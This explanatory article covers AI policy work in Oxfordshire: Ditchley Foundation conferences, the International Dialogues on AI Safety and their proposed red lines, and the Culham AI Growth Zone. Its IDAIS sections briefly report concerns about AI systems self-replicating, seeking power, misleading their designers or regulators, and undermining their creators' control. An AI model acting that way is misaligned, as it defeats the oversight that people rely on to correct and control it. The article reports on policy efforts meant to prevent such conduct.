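# AI in Oxfordshire: the Ditchley safety dialogue, the Culham AI Growth Zone and Harwell

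## Three Oxfordshire sites, and Ditchley's meetings on AI

Ditchley Park is a country house near Charlbury run by a charity, the Ditchley Foundation, which holds private conferences there on international affairs. The UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), a public body, owns the Culham Campus, south of Oxford, the home of British fusion research. In January 2025 the government named Culham the UK's first AI Growth Zone, a site for large AI data centres that gets help with power and planning. Harwell, a short drive from Culham, is a national science campus with large computing and quantum facilities. Another public body, the Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC), runs many of its laboratories.

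Much of the discussion of AI at Ditchley concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some of it is track II dialogue, in which people who do not speak for their governments discuss matters of state. Americans and Soviets held a long series of such talks, the Dartmouth Conferences, from the early 1960s. Ditchley's best-known track II meeting on AI was the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, held there by Chinese and Western scientists in October 2023. The Foundation's own AI conferences started earlier. Their participants come mostly from allied democracies and include serving officials and company executives.

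### The Foundation and its money

The philanthropist Sir David Wills set up the Ditchley Foundation in 1958 to support the alliance between the United States and Europe by bringing decision makers and experts together. Memories of the Second World War and the dangers of the Cold War motivated him, according to the foundation's *Our Governance*. American and Canadian sister foundations, set up in 1964 and 1981, recruit participants and sponsor their travel, and a German board followed in 2023. The house suited the purpose, since Winston Churchill had spent wartime weekends there and met the American envoy Harry Hopkins to work on the lend-lease agreement. Ditchley staff described this history to the Taiwanese minister Audrey Tang in February 2022, in a conversation published by SayIt, an online transcript archive.

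The same staff told Tang that Ditchley is not a think tank. They said the Foundation draws on a loose community of about 10,000 people, many of them senior decision makers, for conferences of 30 to 40 people and discussions of eight to ten. Guests pay nothing for board and lodging. The staff attributed the Foundation's strong connections in Silicon Valley to its director, James Arroyo, who had spent 26 years in the Foreign Office and finished as its head of data.

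Donors gave the Ditchley Foundation £1.047 million in the year to March 2024. *The Council's Annual Report and Accounts 2023-2024* names Microsoft, Deutsche Bank, General Motors, the University of California, Berkeley, and the MacArthur and Lumina foundations among them. The Foundation also received a legacy of close to £75 million from Dr Catherine Wills. The Charity Commission's *Financial history THE DITCHLEY FOUNDATION* shows income rising from £1.59 million in 2022-23 to £76.71 million in 2023-24, against spending of £4.52 million. For years before that, the Foundation had spent more than twice its income and drawn on its investments for the rest. It now needs any single donor much less, which bears on whose interests shape the programme.

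### How a conference runs

The programme in the Ditchley Foundation's *Artificial intelligence and national security in 2025* (2025) illustrates how Ditchley runs its meetings. Guests arrive for lunch on a Thursday and spend the afternoon in the library, first at a briefing on the state of AI and then in two plenary sessions, where anyone who wants to speak raises a nameplate. On Friday they split into three working groups, each of which meets twice before its chair and rapporteur report back to everyone. Nobody records the discussions, but a rapporteur for the whole conference picks out any conclusions and points of disagreement. Some participants then brief an invited outside audience over Zoom, and the day ends with a black-tie dinner.

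Ditchley's meetings all take place under the Ditchley Rule, which lets participants use what was said but never disclose who said it. According to the Ditchley Foundation, the Rule also covers conversations outside the formal sessions, and everyone attends in a personal capacity. The better-known rule of Chatham House, the London policy institute, is slightly different because it also forbids revealing the identity of anyone else who took part. Ditchley's conference reports include a list of participants, according to the Foundation's *Past Events*. Wilton Park, the British government's conference centre, gives participant lists only to the people attending, according to its *Event format*.

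An outsider can therefore learn who took part at Ditchley and roughly what they discussed, but not who said what. The reports are the director's personal reflections and do not bind any participant.

### The first AI meetings, 2020 to 2022

The conference of 20-22 February 2020 covered AI alongside genetic engineering, quantum computing and financial technology. Julie Brill, a Microsoft vice president, chaired it. The guests included an Extinction Rebellion campaigner, a Trades Union Congress official and Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols. Most of the argument about Britain concerned dependence. According to the Ditchley Foundation's *Technology, society and the state* (2020), one participant compared the country to "an agrarian economy commenting on the industrial revolution in another country", which others disputed. Some argued that Britain could influence the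 ethics of technology only by building major companies of its own. Others replied that national competition was a poor way to handle shared problems such as climate change. The report's suggestions, under the heading "Ideas, not consensus", included a national strategy for AI in education and another for public data.

In 2022 Ditchley and the Institute of AI, chaired by the British MP Darren Jones, held two events on the EU's draft AI Act. Legislators came from New Zealand, Taiwan, Canada, Portugal and the European Parliament. The Institute of AI's *Global Implications of the EU’s AI Act* lists the subjects debated, including how the Act relates to regulation elsewhere, but gives no conclusions.

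### "AI and creative destruction", February 2023

The mood was quite different at the conference of 23-24 February 2023, held less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Ditchley Foundation's *AI and creative destruction* (2023), a twelve-page note by the director, lists about forty participants. They included Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind, and people from Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Stability AI and the Korean company Naver. Sir Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, also attended, as did the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge and Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture. The government participants included Dame Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, and officials from the science department and the Cabinet Office. The technology investors Ian Hogarth and Matt Clifford also came.

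The conference began with demonstrations. In one, a Korean system telephoned elderly people to check on them and asked about ailments they had mentioned in earlier calls, which many listeners found uncanny. Someone then explained that developers grow large language models (systems that learn from huge amounts of text) rather than write them. Nobody can read through such a model and debug it like ordinary software, so alignment, or getting the system to do what its user intended, looked like a deep problem that would take a long time to solve.

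Participants argued repeatedly about how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can match people across most intellectual work) might arrive. Some thought it could take as little as "zero to three years", a period that ended in February 2026. Other scientists were more relaxed. In September 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, still put AGI a few years away. By his estimate, the participants' shortest timelines were too short, though people mean different things by AGI.

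The case for a slowdown was that effective global regulators were increasingly absent and national ones were weak, uninformed or blocked, while companies were racing each other, as were states. Some participants reasoned that if nobody could regulate generative AI effectively for the time being, slowing its development and release was the only responsible step. Arroyo added that "no one really expected that to happen."

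The remaining proposals were for living with fast progress, and they conflicted. One was to move the riskiest work into government-controlled laboratories, in case a company accidentally created AGI, or something close to it that ran out of control and damaged the internet. The director's note also mentions that closed institutions such as CERN and Los Alamos might offer lessons. Another proposal was to give every country, company and individual a personal open-source AI agent, so that each had some leverage. People who thought the technology could still be contained had reason to cut the number of developers and restrict access, while those who thought it had already escaped had reason to spread it as widely as possible. Some in the room called open source itself a danger.

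Participants asked whether governments should try to secure access to clusters of tens of thousands of high-end GPUs, the chips that train these models, and perhaps train "sovereign" models of their own. They agreed that no country could work at the leading edge without such chips. But the Ditchley Foundation's note cautions that Britain could not start an AI race and expect to win it, and that a focus on computing does nothing about harms from the way people use AI. Participants also mentioned AI's energy use, which has since become a practical matter at Culham, but did not discuss it properly.

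Arroyo headed his list of recommendations "not consensus but arising in the discussion", so they were not an agreed programme. The calls for state laboratories and for a slowdown came from a few unnamed people rather than from Ditchley itself.

### Work, education and national security, 2024 and 2025

Ditchley held two AI conferences in early 2024. The first, in January, was about how democratic states could best use AI. The second, on 22-24 February, was about work and education, and its guests included the British schools minister Baroness Barran, Ontario's education minister, and Imran Shafi, the UK science department's director for AI policy. Participants heard that some employers were already considering dramatic cuts in graduate recruitment, but optimists outnumbered pessimists. The Ditchley Foundation's *The impact of AI on work and education* (2024) recommended collecting evidence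 on how organisations are responding to AI, giving businesses a reason to share their data on its effects, and informing the public.

For its national security conference of 27 February to 1 March 2025, the Ditchley Foundation asked in the terms of reference whether AI needed an equivalent of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with inspections, and whether the pursuit of AGI should become a national or international project. It also returned to computing, which a Ditchley meeting of investors and officials had discussed in November 2024. That meeting had proposed "TRAIN", a transatlantic network that would pool GPU access and data sets so that allies could do more of their own AI development.

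Almost everyone at the conference agreed that AI would be transformative and that it was moving faster than they had expected. They felt that governments understood this intellectually but had not yet acted on it, and that the gap between what governments said about AI and what they did was growing. Their advice, in the Ditchley Foundation's short published summary, was that leaders should take part in realistic crisis exercises to experience the scale of the coming change. This is sensible advice, since another briefing paper would only add to the understanding that governments already had. The summary does not identify any government that agreed to hold such an exercise.

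### The meetings of 2026

Less is public about Ditchley's 2026 meetings. According to the Ditchley Foundation's *AI and work* (2026), the meeting of that name on 26-28 February aimed to draw lessons for the wider economy from the way AI was already changing jobs in national security, defence and science. Ditchley also hoped to find "no regret" actions, meaning steps worth taking however AI develops. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and an AI investor, contributed to a briefing on 14 April about AI's effects on economies and nation-states, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley Science and Technology Group Discussion, Spring 2026* (2026). On 4-6 November Ditchley and the Lumina Foundation held a summit on how higher education should adapt. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley-Lumina Summit* (2026) provides an outline and photographs. None of the three event pages has a summary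 of findings or a list of participants.

Ditchley's most visible AI work of the year took place in Scotland, where it facilitated a meeting of AI leaders hosted by King Charles III at Dumfries House on 17 September. Stan (2026), in *We will not lose control of our destiny*, reported that the meeting produced no commitments. Ditchley then helped with confidential discussions, and on 4 December it published ten Dumfries House Principles. According to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), they state that AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and that humans must always control it. Constantin (2026), in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, reported that Google DeepMind, Nvidia and OpenAI helped to draw them up. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says the principles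 are values against which people can judge a company's choices and do not prescribe a regulatory system.

### Candour and influence

These meetings are open to objection because Ditchley chooses its guests, and companies with a lot of money at stake talk in private to the officials who may regulate them. Microsoft is a donor as well as a regular participant. The Ditchley Rule also prevents readers from knowing who said what, which they need to know to judge the claims. The person who estimated in 2023 that AGI was zero to three years away might have been an academic, a safety advocate or a founder looking for investors, and the estimate deserves different weight in each case.

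The usual defence of confidentiality is that people speak more candidly. An employee who thinks the company's product could run out of control, or an official who thinks the government has no plan, can say so at Ditchley without it appearing in a newspaper. The 2023 note offers some support for this, as Arroyo found it striking that people so invested in generative AI kept returning to its dangers. But the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023, so people in the industry hardly needed privacy to admit the danger. Privacy probably matters more for officials, who seldom criticise their own governments in public.

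There is plenty of evidence that Ditchley has access to policymakers. In April 2023 it worked with the US National Security Council on a meeting about controls on investment in Chinese technology. Darren Jones and several other MPs sat on its committees in 2023-24. Hogarth became head of the British government's AI taskforce within months of the February 2023 conference, and Clifford helped to prepare the Bletchley Park summit and later wrote the plan that recommended AI Growth Zones. But both men were already well connected, and nothing on record links a government decision to a conversation at the house. The Ditchley Foundation's trustees say their main route to impact is "through people", concede that the benefits are often hard to quantify, and rely on participants' testimonials.

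The Dumfries House Principles may offer a better test of influence, because they provide a text to compare. On 30 November 2026, four days before they came out, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans had to remain in control of AI. He wants G20 leaders to ratify a global agreement in Manchester in November 2027. If that agreement uses wording from the principles, it would be firmer evidence of influence than a guest list.

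## The first International Dialogue on AI Safety, October 2023, and what followed

Guests at the Ditchley Foundation's own AI conferences came mostly from allied democracies, but the group that met at the house in October 2023 included senior scientists from China. Four people convened the meeting. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Stuart Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, was the founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua. The meeting was the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), closed meetings of senior Chinese and Western AI scientists that end in public joint statements.

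FAR.AI, an American non-profit that researches AI safety, organised and facilitated the meeting, according to its own *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Its partners were the Ditchley Foundation and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell heads at Berkeley. The joint statement came out on 31 October, in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The next day the British government opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The scientists hoped to inform talks between governments, but one day left them little time, because officials usually settle most of a summit's declaration beforehand. The scientists may have had more influence in person, as some of the Chinese signatories attended the summit.

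### Who signed

Only four of the statement's nineteen signatories worked at institutions in China. They were Yao, Zhang, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and HongJiang Zhang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, a state-funded institute that builds large models. The others included the physicist Max Tegmark, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, a former head of the UK Government Office for AI and a PhD student in Zurich. Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic signed. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio and is probably the best-known scientist to warn about AI, did not join until the second dialogue.

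So the list is weak evidence of what Chinese AI researchers in general think. But Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang are prominent enough that their signatures made it harder to dismiss worry about extreme risks as purely Western.

### The six demands

The signatories wrote that AI may pose "an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", through misuse or because future systems escape human control. They wanted governments to require anyone creating, selling or using a model above a certain capability threshold to register it, including open-source copies and derivatives. They did not say where the threshold should be. A register of everyone who uses a downloadable model would be far harder to keep than one of the few companies that can train such a model.

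Governments would also monitor large data centres and track AI incidents. Developers of frontier models would have to accept independent audits of their information security and model safety. They would give the authorities their risk assessments and, more unusually, predictions of how their systems would behave in outside tests and after release. An auditor could later compare those predictions with what happened, which is a fair test of whether a company understands its product.

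The fourth demand was for red lines, meaning AI behaviours or capabilities that developers or governments agree must never be allowed. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down the system and all its copies immediately, and governments would cooperate to keep this possible. The statement does not list the red lines. It also leaves a practical problem with open-source models, because nobody can shut down copies that strangers have already downloaded.

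Before deploying a system, developers would have to show, "to regulators' satisfaction", that it would not cross the red lines. For the most advanced models, they would have to show this during training as well. Russell said that companies unable to do so "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." The signatories also thought adequate safety still required immense research progress. Together, these positions come close to a halt on the most advanced models until the science improves, although the signatories did not call for one.

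Finally, they asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and government agencies to fund academic and non-profit work in at least the same proportion. According to *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, 24 researchers including Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang had already asked for a third in an article on managing AI risks, though for safety and ethics together.

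The signatories asked only for an "international coordination process", although press coverage at the time described a demand for an international regulatory body. The meeting took place at Ditchley, earlier in October, but Gardels mistakenly placed it at Bletchley Park in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

### The Bletchley Declaration

The governments at Bletchley agreed to much less, and made none of the six Ditchley demands an obligation. The EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration in which they recognised serious risks from frontier AI and resolved to support a research network and keep talking.

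Some observers doubted that even this much agreement would last. The United States had tightened its restrictions on the sale of advanced chips to China two weeks earlier. In *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023), Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security called American policy "something close to economic war". He also suspected that Chinese academics had cleared their warnings with officials first. He thought this could mean that Beijing shared their concern, or that it saw safety talks as a way to buy time for its own developers. Robert Trager of Oxford University was more hopeful, and pointed out that Washington and Moscow had agreed on nuclear non-proliferation while on bad terms. Trager later signed two IDAIS statements.

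### What such dialogues can do

On the day the statement came out, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers of such meetings. Fynn Heide had signed the Ditchley statement and was its press contact. He later co-founded the Safe AI Forum, which now runs the dialogue series. The guide helps show what people close to the dialogues hoped for, but it is not an independent assessment of them, and Guest, Aird and Heide wrote that they had limited experience of safety dialogues.

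They mainly hoped that meetings would spread concern about AI risk and prepare the way for formal cooperation. American and Chinese developers might each neglect a safety measure because they expect the other side to do the same. If experts from both countries publicly say they are worried, each side has some reason to think the other might adopt the measure too. The effect is limited because scientists cannot promise anything on behalf of the companies or governments that would have to act.

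The guide's main precedent is the Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain from 1957 to discuss nuclear arms control. Gardels credits them with influencing several treaties, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Guest and colleagues write that Pugwash lost credibility in the United States because a major funder, Cyrus Eaton, seemed biased towards communism, and that President Johnson's administration kept its distance for fear of political attacks. They add that Soviet participants were closer to their government than American ones were. They expected a similar imbalance in AI dialogues, which might limit what Chinese participants could say and affect how others interpreted it.

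The guide also lists ways a dialogue could do harm. Participants might leave more excited about powerful AI than worried about it, or pass on technical knowledge that helps a rival build it. Critics at home might accuse them of helping an adversary or of conducting unauthorised foreign policy, and the safety cause would then lose some of its best advocates. To reduce these risks, the guide suggests sticking to conceptual questions, avoiding military uses of AI, inviting people from third countries and meeting somewhere fairly neutral, such as Singapore or Switzerland. Ditchley was a slightly odd choice by that standard, because its foundation exists to support the transatlantic alliance. The organisers have since alternated between China and Europe.

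### Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London

The scientists supplied the missing red lines in Beijing on 10-11 March 2024. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they wrote that no AI system should:

- be able to make copies of itself, or more capable versions, unless people have expressly agreed and taken part;
- take actions to increase its own power unduly;
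- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines.

Three of these concern what a system can do, whether or not it does it. A developer can test for such capabilities before release, but can also cross one of these lines unintentionally, because a model that improves at programming in general also gets better at breaking into computers.

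Chinese companies took part this time, and the signatories included the head of Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research. The group presented its proposal to senior Chinese officials on the second day. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) describes the officials as enthusiastic, but this is the organisers' account and it does not name the officials. Hinton also signed, probably remotely, since Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the World AI Conference of July 2025 describes what appears to have been his first visit to China.

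The scientists discussed enforcement in Venice on 5-8 September 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) sets out a system in which developers test every model. A model that crosses an early-warning threshold needs a "safety case", a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that its design is safe, as engineers provide in other dangerous industries. States would need to check each other's claims without seeing commercial secrets, so the scientists asked for research into verification, including audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. They also now wanted an international body, which could make access to markets depend on compliance.

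The Venice signatories softened the spending demand, asking for research funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of global AI research and development, whereas the version that Gardels printed still has a target of a third. In a New York Times report that Portside republished, Hadfield explained the need for emergency planning by asking "who are you going to call?" if a catastrophe happened in six months' time.

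At the Shanghai meeting of 22-25 July 2025, the scientists warned about deception by AI, writing that some existing systems already showed the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They asked for safety assurance from developers, red lines that outsiders could verify, and research into systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI noted that much of this repeated earlier statements, but with greater urgency. Hinton also met Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the 24-person Politburo, though the official account does not specify which risks they discussed.

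The fifth dialogue took place at the Royal Society in London on 17-19 April 2026, co-hosted by an Oxford University institute. It dealt mainly with people using AI to carry out attacks. According to the statement in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), AI will give people with minimal resources "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities" within a year, and biological misuse will follow soon after. The signatories said the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate. They wanted a legal compact, not just voluntary promises, to set the thresholds at which governments and developers test a model and delay its release. For open models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released, they suggested removing dangerous biological knowledge from the training data.

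The London statement is also far from the series' original position. At Ditchley, the scientists wanted any system that crossed a line to be shut down immediately. The London statement says that frontier systems could find and exploit vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser, which puts them at least close to the Beijing line on cyberattacks, but it asks for testing, delayed release and identity checks. These requests are more realistic, and they suggest that the signatories no longer expected governments to shut systems down.

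### The demands at December 2026

No government has met any of the six demands in full. The European Union has come closest on registration. Since August 2025, developers have had to notify the European Commission of any general-purpose model, including open-source ones, trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The rule does not cover everyone who sells or uses such a model. China already had a register of algorithms in 2023, but Concordia AI pointed out that its purpose was not frontier safety.

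President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, issued the day before the Ditchley statement came out, required companies to report large computing clusters and the biggest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. There has been more progress on incident tracking. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and California passed a law with a similar duty in 2025.

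The demand for audits has had the most recent success. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The agreement carries out voluntary commitments from September, whereas the Ditchley signatories wanted governments to make audits compulsory. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027. The value of the audits will depend largely on how much the auditors can see and whether they can publish their findings.

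The idea of red lines has spread, but it has not become law. The World Economic Forum (2025) mentioned the Beijing statement in an article on the subject, and the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments for an international agreement. The most concrete version is a framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory published with Concordia AI in July 2025. It sets red lines and earlier warning indicators for risks such as cyberattack, self-replication and deception, and the laboratory tested 18 leading models against them. Nobody outside the laboratory has to follow it. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models, but the governor vetoed it.

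China requires a kind of proof before deployment, though for different dangers. Providers of generative AI must pass a security review before they offer a service to the public. Under the draft standard of October 2023, a model had to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of 1,000 test questions, mostly on topics such as political content, discrimination and privacy. Elsewhere, developers mainly judge safety for themselves. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

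No leading developer is known to have met the demand to spend a third of its research budget on safety. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI, but it disbanded the team in May 2024.

It is hard to credit the dialogues with later progress, because the EU was drafting its AI Act before the Ditchley meeting and many other researchers were asking for audits and incident reports. The case for their influence is stronger in China, where several IDAIS participants are senior figures with access to officials. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes how leading experts there built the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to other governments' safety institutes. An official confirmed in July 2025 that the association had government support.

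### Official talks between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments have since started to discuss AI incidents directly. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September 2026 during trade talks. According to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), the American side proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that experts saw room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management despite deep mistrust, including accusations of AI theft.

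President Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington. In *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology wrote on 25 September that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. A day later, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the two sides had agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round in November. The White House gave a similar account, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). Neither government appears to have published an outcome from the November round, so it is unclear whether the channel works yet.

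The two governments may also mean different things by risk. In 2026 Xi spoke publicly about the danger of losing control of AI, his first known mention of it. But a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* doubted that China's leaders share safety researchers' worry about systems that pursue the wrong goals, since party writers also use "human control" to mean preserving human judgement and power. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) treats global safeguards against loss of control as not yet secured, and argues that Britain needs the support of both countries.

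There is no known public evidence that the scientists' dialogues led to the incident channel. The Venice signatories asked for incident reporting and a global contingency plan two years earlier, and the London statement called for leading AI countries to share information about cyber threats. But others were working on the same idea. In July 2025 Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment and several university institutes held a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination. The hosts included Trager's institute at Oxford and one at Tsinghua led by Xue Lan, and both men had signed IDAIS statements. If officials picked up the idea from academics, they could have heard it from the same people at an IDAIS dialogue or at a workshop like the one in Shanghai.

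## Culham, the first AI Growth Zone, January 2025 to December 2026

In the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, published on 13 January 2025, Matt Clifford proposed AI Growth Zones to speed up the building of data centres and suggested Culham as a possible pilot. He had attended the Ditchley conference of February 2023, where guests discussed national computing capacity.

Ministers agreed the same day in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025). They said a private partner would develop one of Britain's largest AI data centres at Culham, starting with 100 megawatts (MW) and growing to 500 MW. The 500 MW target comes from this response, not from Clifford's plan. Ministers would deliver the zone "subject to the agreement of a public-private partnership" that benefited the local area, fusion research and the country's AI infrastructure, so naming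 Culham did not commit anyone to build there.

### What designation gives a site

The details came ten months later, in the UK government's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025). The main benefit is faster access to electricity. Britain has a long queue for grid connections, and some of the projects in it are speculative. The government planned to give growth zones priority when another project dropped out of the queue, and to reserve capacity for them at particular connection points. It was also exploring whether developers could build their own high-voltage lines and substations instead of waiting for the network operator. It estimated that these measures together could bring power to a site up to five years sooner.

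Some zones will also get cheaper electricity from April 2027. The discount is up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East, but Culham gets no discount. The discounts go to places where extra demand helps the grid, such as Scotland, where wind farms sometimes generate more than the lines can carry south. By that reasoning, Oxfordshire is not an especially good place for a very large new electricity user.

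Each zone can receive an initial £5 million for skills, local start-ups and the use of AI. English councils will keep all the growth in business rates, the tax on commercial property, for 25 years. The government put this at roughly £5 million to £10 million a year for each completed site.

Press reports exaggerated the planning changes. UKTN's *‘Exciting plans’ ahead for Culham, Britain’s first AI growth zone* reported that normal planning rules "will be waived", and its *Welcome to Culham* said they "would be suspended". Clifford had suggested only a streamlined approval process, and ministers used similar words in Parliament. Under the November 2025 policy, most AI data centres still need permission through the standard local process. The government wanted national guidance to favour AI data centres, and set aside £4.5 million for specialists and grants to help councils assess applications.

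Ministers can also take an application from a council and decide it themselves. Angela Rayner, then deputy prime minister, had already reviewed decisions to block two data centres elsewhere, according to Computer Weekly. A council's refusal might therefore not be final, but a developer still has to apply.

The UK government now labels *Delivering AI Growth Zones* a publication of Keir Starmer's government, which left office in 2026. The document is a good guide to what ministers intended, but several of the measures still needed consultation or legislation when it came out.

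### Why Culham came first

For 40 years Culham was home to the Joint European Torus (JET), an experimental fusion machine. JET was a tokamak, a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic fields hold plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have separated into charged particles. JET needed enormous bursts of electricity, so when it closed, UKAEA had a large spare grid connection on land the public already owned.

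UKAEA began looking for a computing partner before growth zones existed. The Stack's *Supercomputer cluster planned for site of shut-down European fusion reactor* covered a 2024 tender in which UKAEA offered plots of up to 38,000 square metres and a power supply of 575 MW at peak or 144 MW continuously.

JET ran in short pulses, and its record-breaking one lasted five seconds. A data centre draws power day and night, so the continuous figure is the relevant one. A supply of 144 MW is enough for the first 100 MW, but 500 MW would require much more from the network.

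Tim Bestwick, UKAEA's chief technology officer, told UKTN that the zone brought together "two opportunities". UKAEA needed a lot of computing to design fusion power plants, and it could reuse its electrical connection and some of its land. Harwell has large scientific computers, but Bestwick said UKAEA's own were "very modest". He said he was excited by the prospect of better access to a big machine at Culham.

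### The search for a developer

UKAEA tested the market on 14 February 2025 with *Mission Led AI Data Centre and a Strategic Investment Partnership Funder* (2025), which offered about 10 acres with connections to both the 132-kilovolt and 400-kilovolt grids and enough spare capacity for roughly 100 MW of continuous power. UKAEA expected up to 20 MW of the facility, or equivalent services, to be available on demand for fusion and other research, and the developer could presumably sell the rest.

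The notice only invited expressions of interest. UKAEA scheduled an information day for 10 March and expected to publish a contract notice on 1 May. In June it appointed SUB1 as adviser on the project (Addison, 2025, *Data centre developer SUB1 enlisted*). SUB1 develops data centres, but UKAEA did not hire it to build this one.

Eighteen months later, neither UKAEA nor the government appears to have named a developer, and there is no public sign of a planning application for the main data centre. UKAEA also wants an investor to fund the wider campus, an idea it raised in the same February 2025 notice. Its *Invitation to Express Interest* asks candidates to come forward.

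Freedom of information data also show no rush of planning activity after the zone was designated. According to Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests*, South Oxfordshire had one relevant planning permission in 2025, compared with five in 2024 and eight in 2023. These numbers are too small to show that designation slowed anything down, and developers may be preparing schemes that they have not yet submitted.

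National announcements add little about Culham. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026) attributes £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs to the five zones designated by then, but does not give Culham's share of either. According to Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Zones* (2026), the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra said in May 2026 that delivery was "underway across multiple sites", but did not name them. Promised investment can also stall. Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Zones: North East* (2026) records that in April 2026 another minister answered a question about OpenAI's decision to pause its Stargate UK project and what this meant for the North East zone.

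Other sites have got further. In the Lanarkshire zone in Scotland, the developer DataVita has secured about £300 million of loans for two data centres, with help from a state guarantee, according to Telecompaper's *DataVita secures GBP 300 mln for data centres*. Closer to Culham, Amazon has applied for detailed approval of four data centre buildings at the former Didcot A power station, which is not in a growth zone. The site already had outline permission from a 2021 application, according to Data Centre Review's *Amazon awaits planning decision on Didcot A data centre*. Unlike Amazon, which knows who will use its buildings, a developer at Culham might have to find customers first.

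The start-up Nscale plans a 50 MW data centre at Loughton in Essex that could grow to 90 MW, but it may have to wait until the 2030s for enough power, according to Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026). Culham should not face that delay for its first 100 MW, provided UKAEA has finished the upgrade to its grid connection that it planned for mid-2026. The grid is therefore unlikely to be the reason Culham lacks a developer.

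### Sunrise

Sunrise, a 1.4 MW supercomputer for fusion research, is the only part of the zone backed by money and hardware. The UK government announced £45 million for it on 16 March 2026 in *£45M for UK’s first AI supercomputer to accelerate fusion energy*. UKAEA's partners are Dell, AMD, Intel, the data storage company WEKA and the University of Cambridge.

The government aimed to have Sunrise running in June. The day after the announcement, *UK's first AI supercomputer set to boost research in Oxfordshire* (Davies, 2026) reported that it should be fully operational by the end of June. The start then slipped, and Culham Campus' *£45 million ‘Sunrise’ AI supercomputer to power new AI Growth Zone* gives October instead. Engineers were assembling the machine in March, and UKAEA published a picture of it in September. But there appears to be no announcement that it has started work, so it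 is unclear whether researchers were using it by early December.

Sunrise is meant to help with several problems in designing a fusion power plant. One is turbulence, in which eddies in the plasma carry heat from the centre towards the walls and cool the fuel. A simulation has to follow both the tiny eddies and the whole plasma. Another is that fast neutrons from fusion gradually damage the structural materials around the plasma, and engineers have few ways to reproduce years of that damage in a laboratory.

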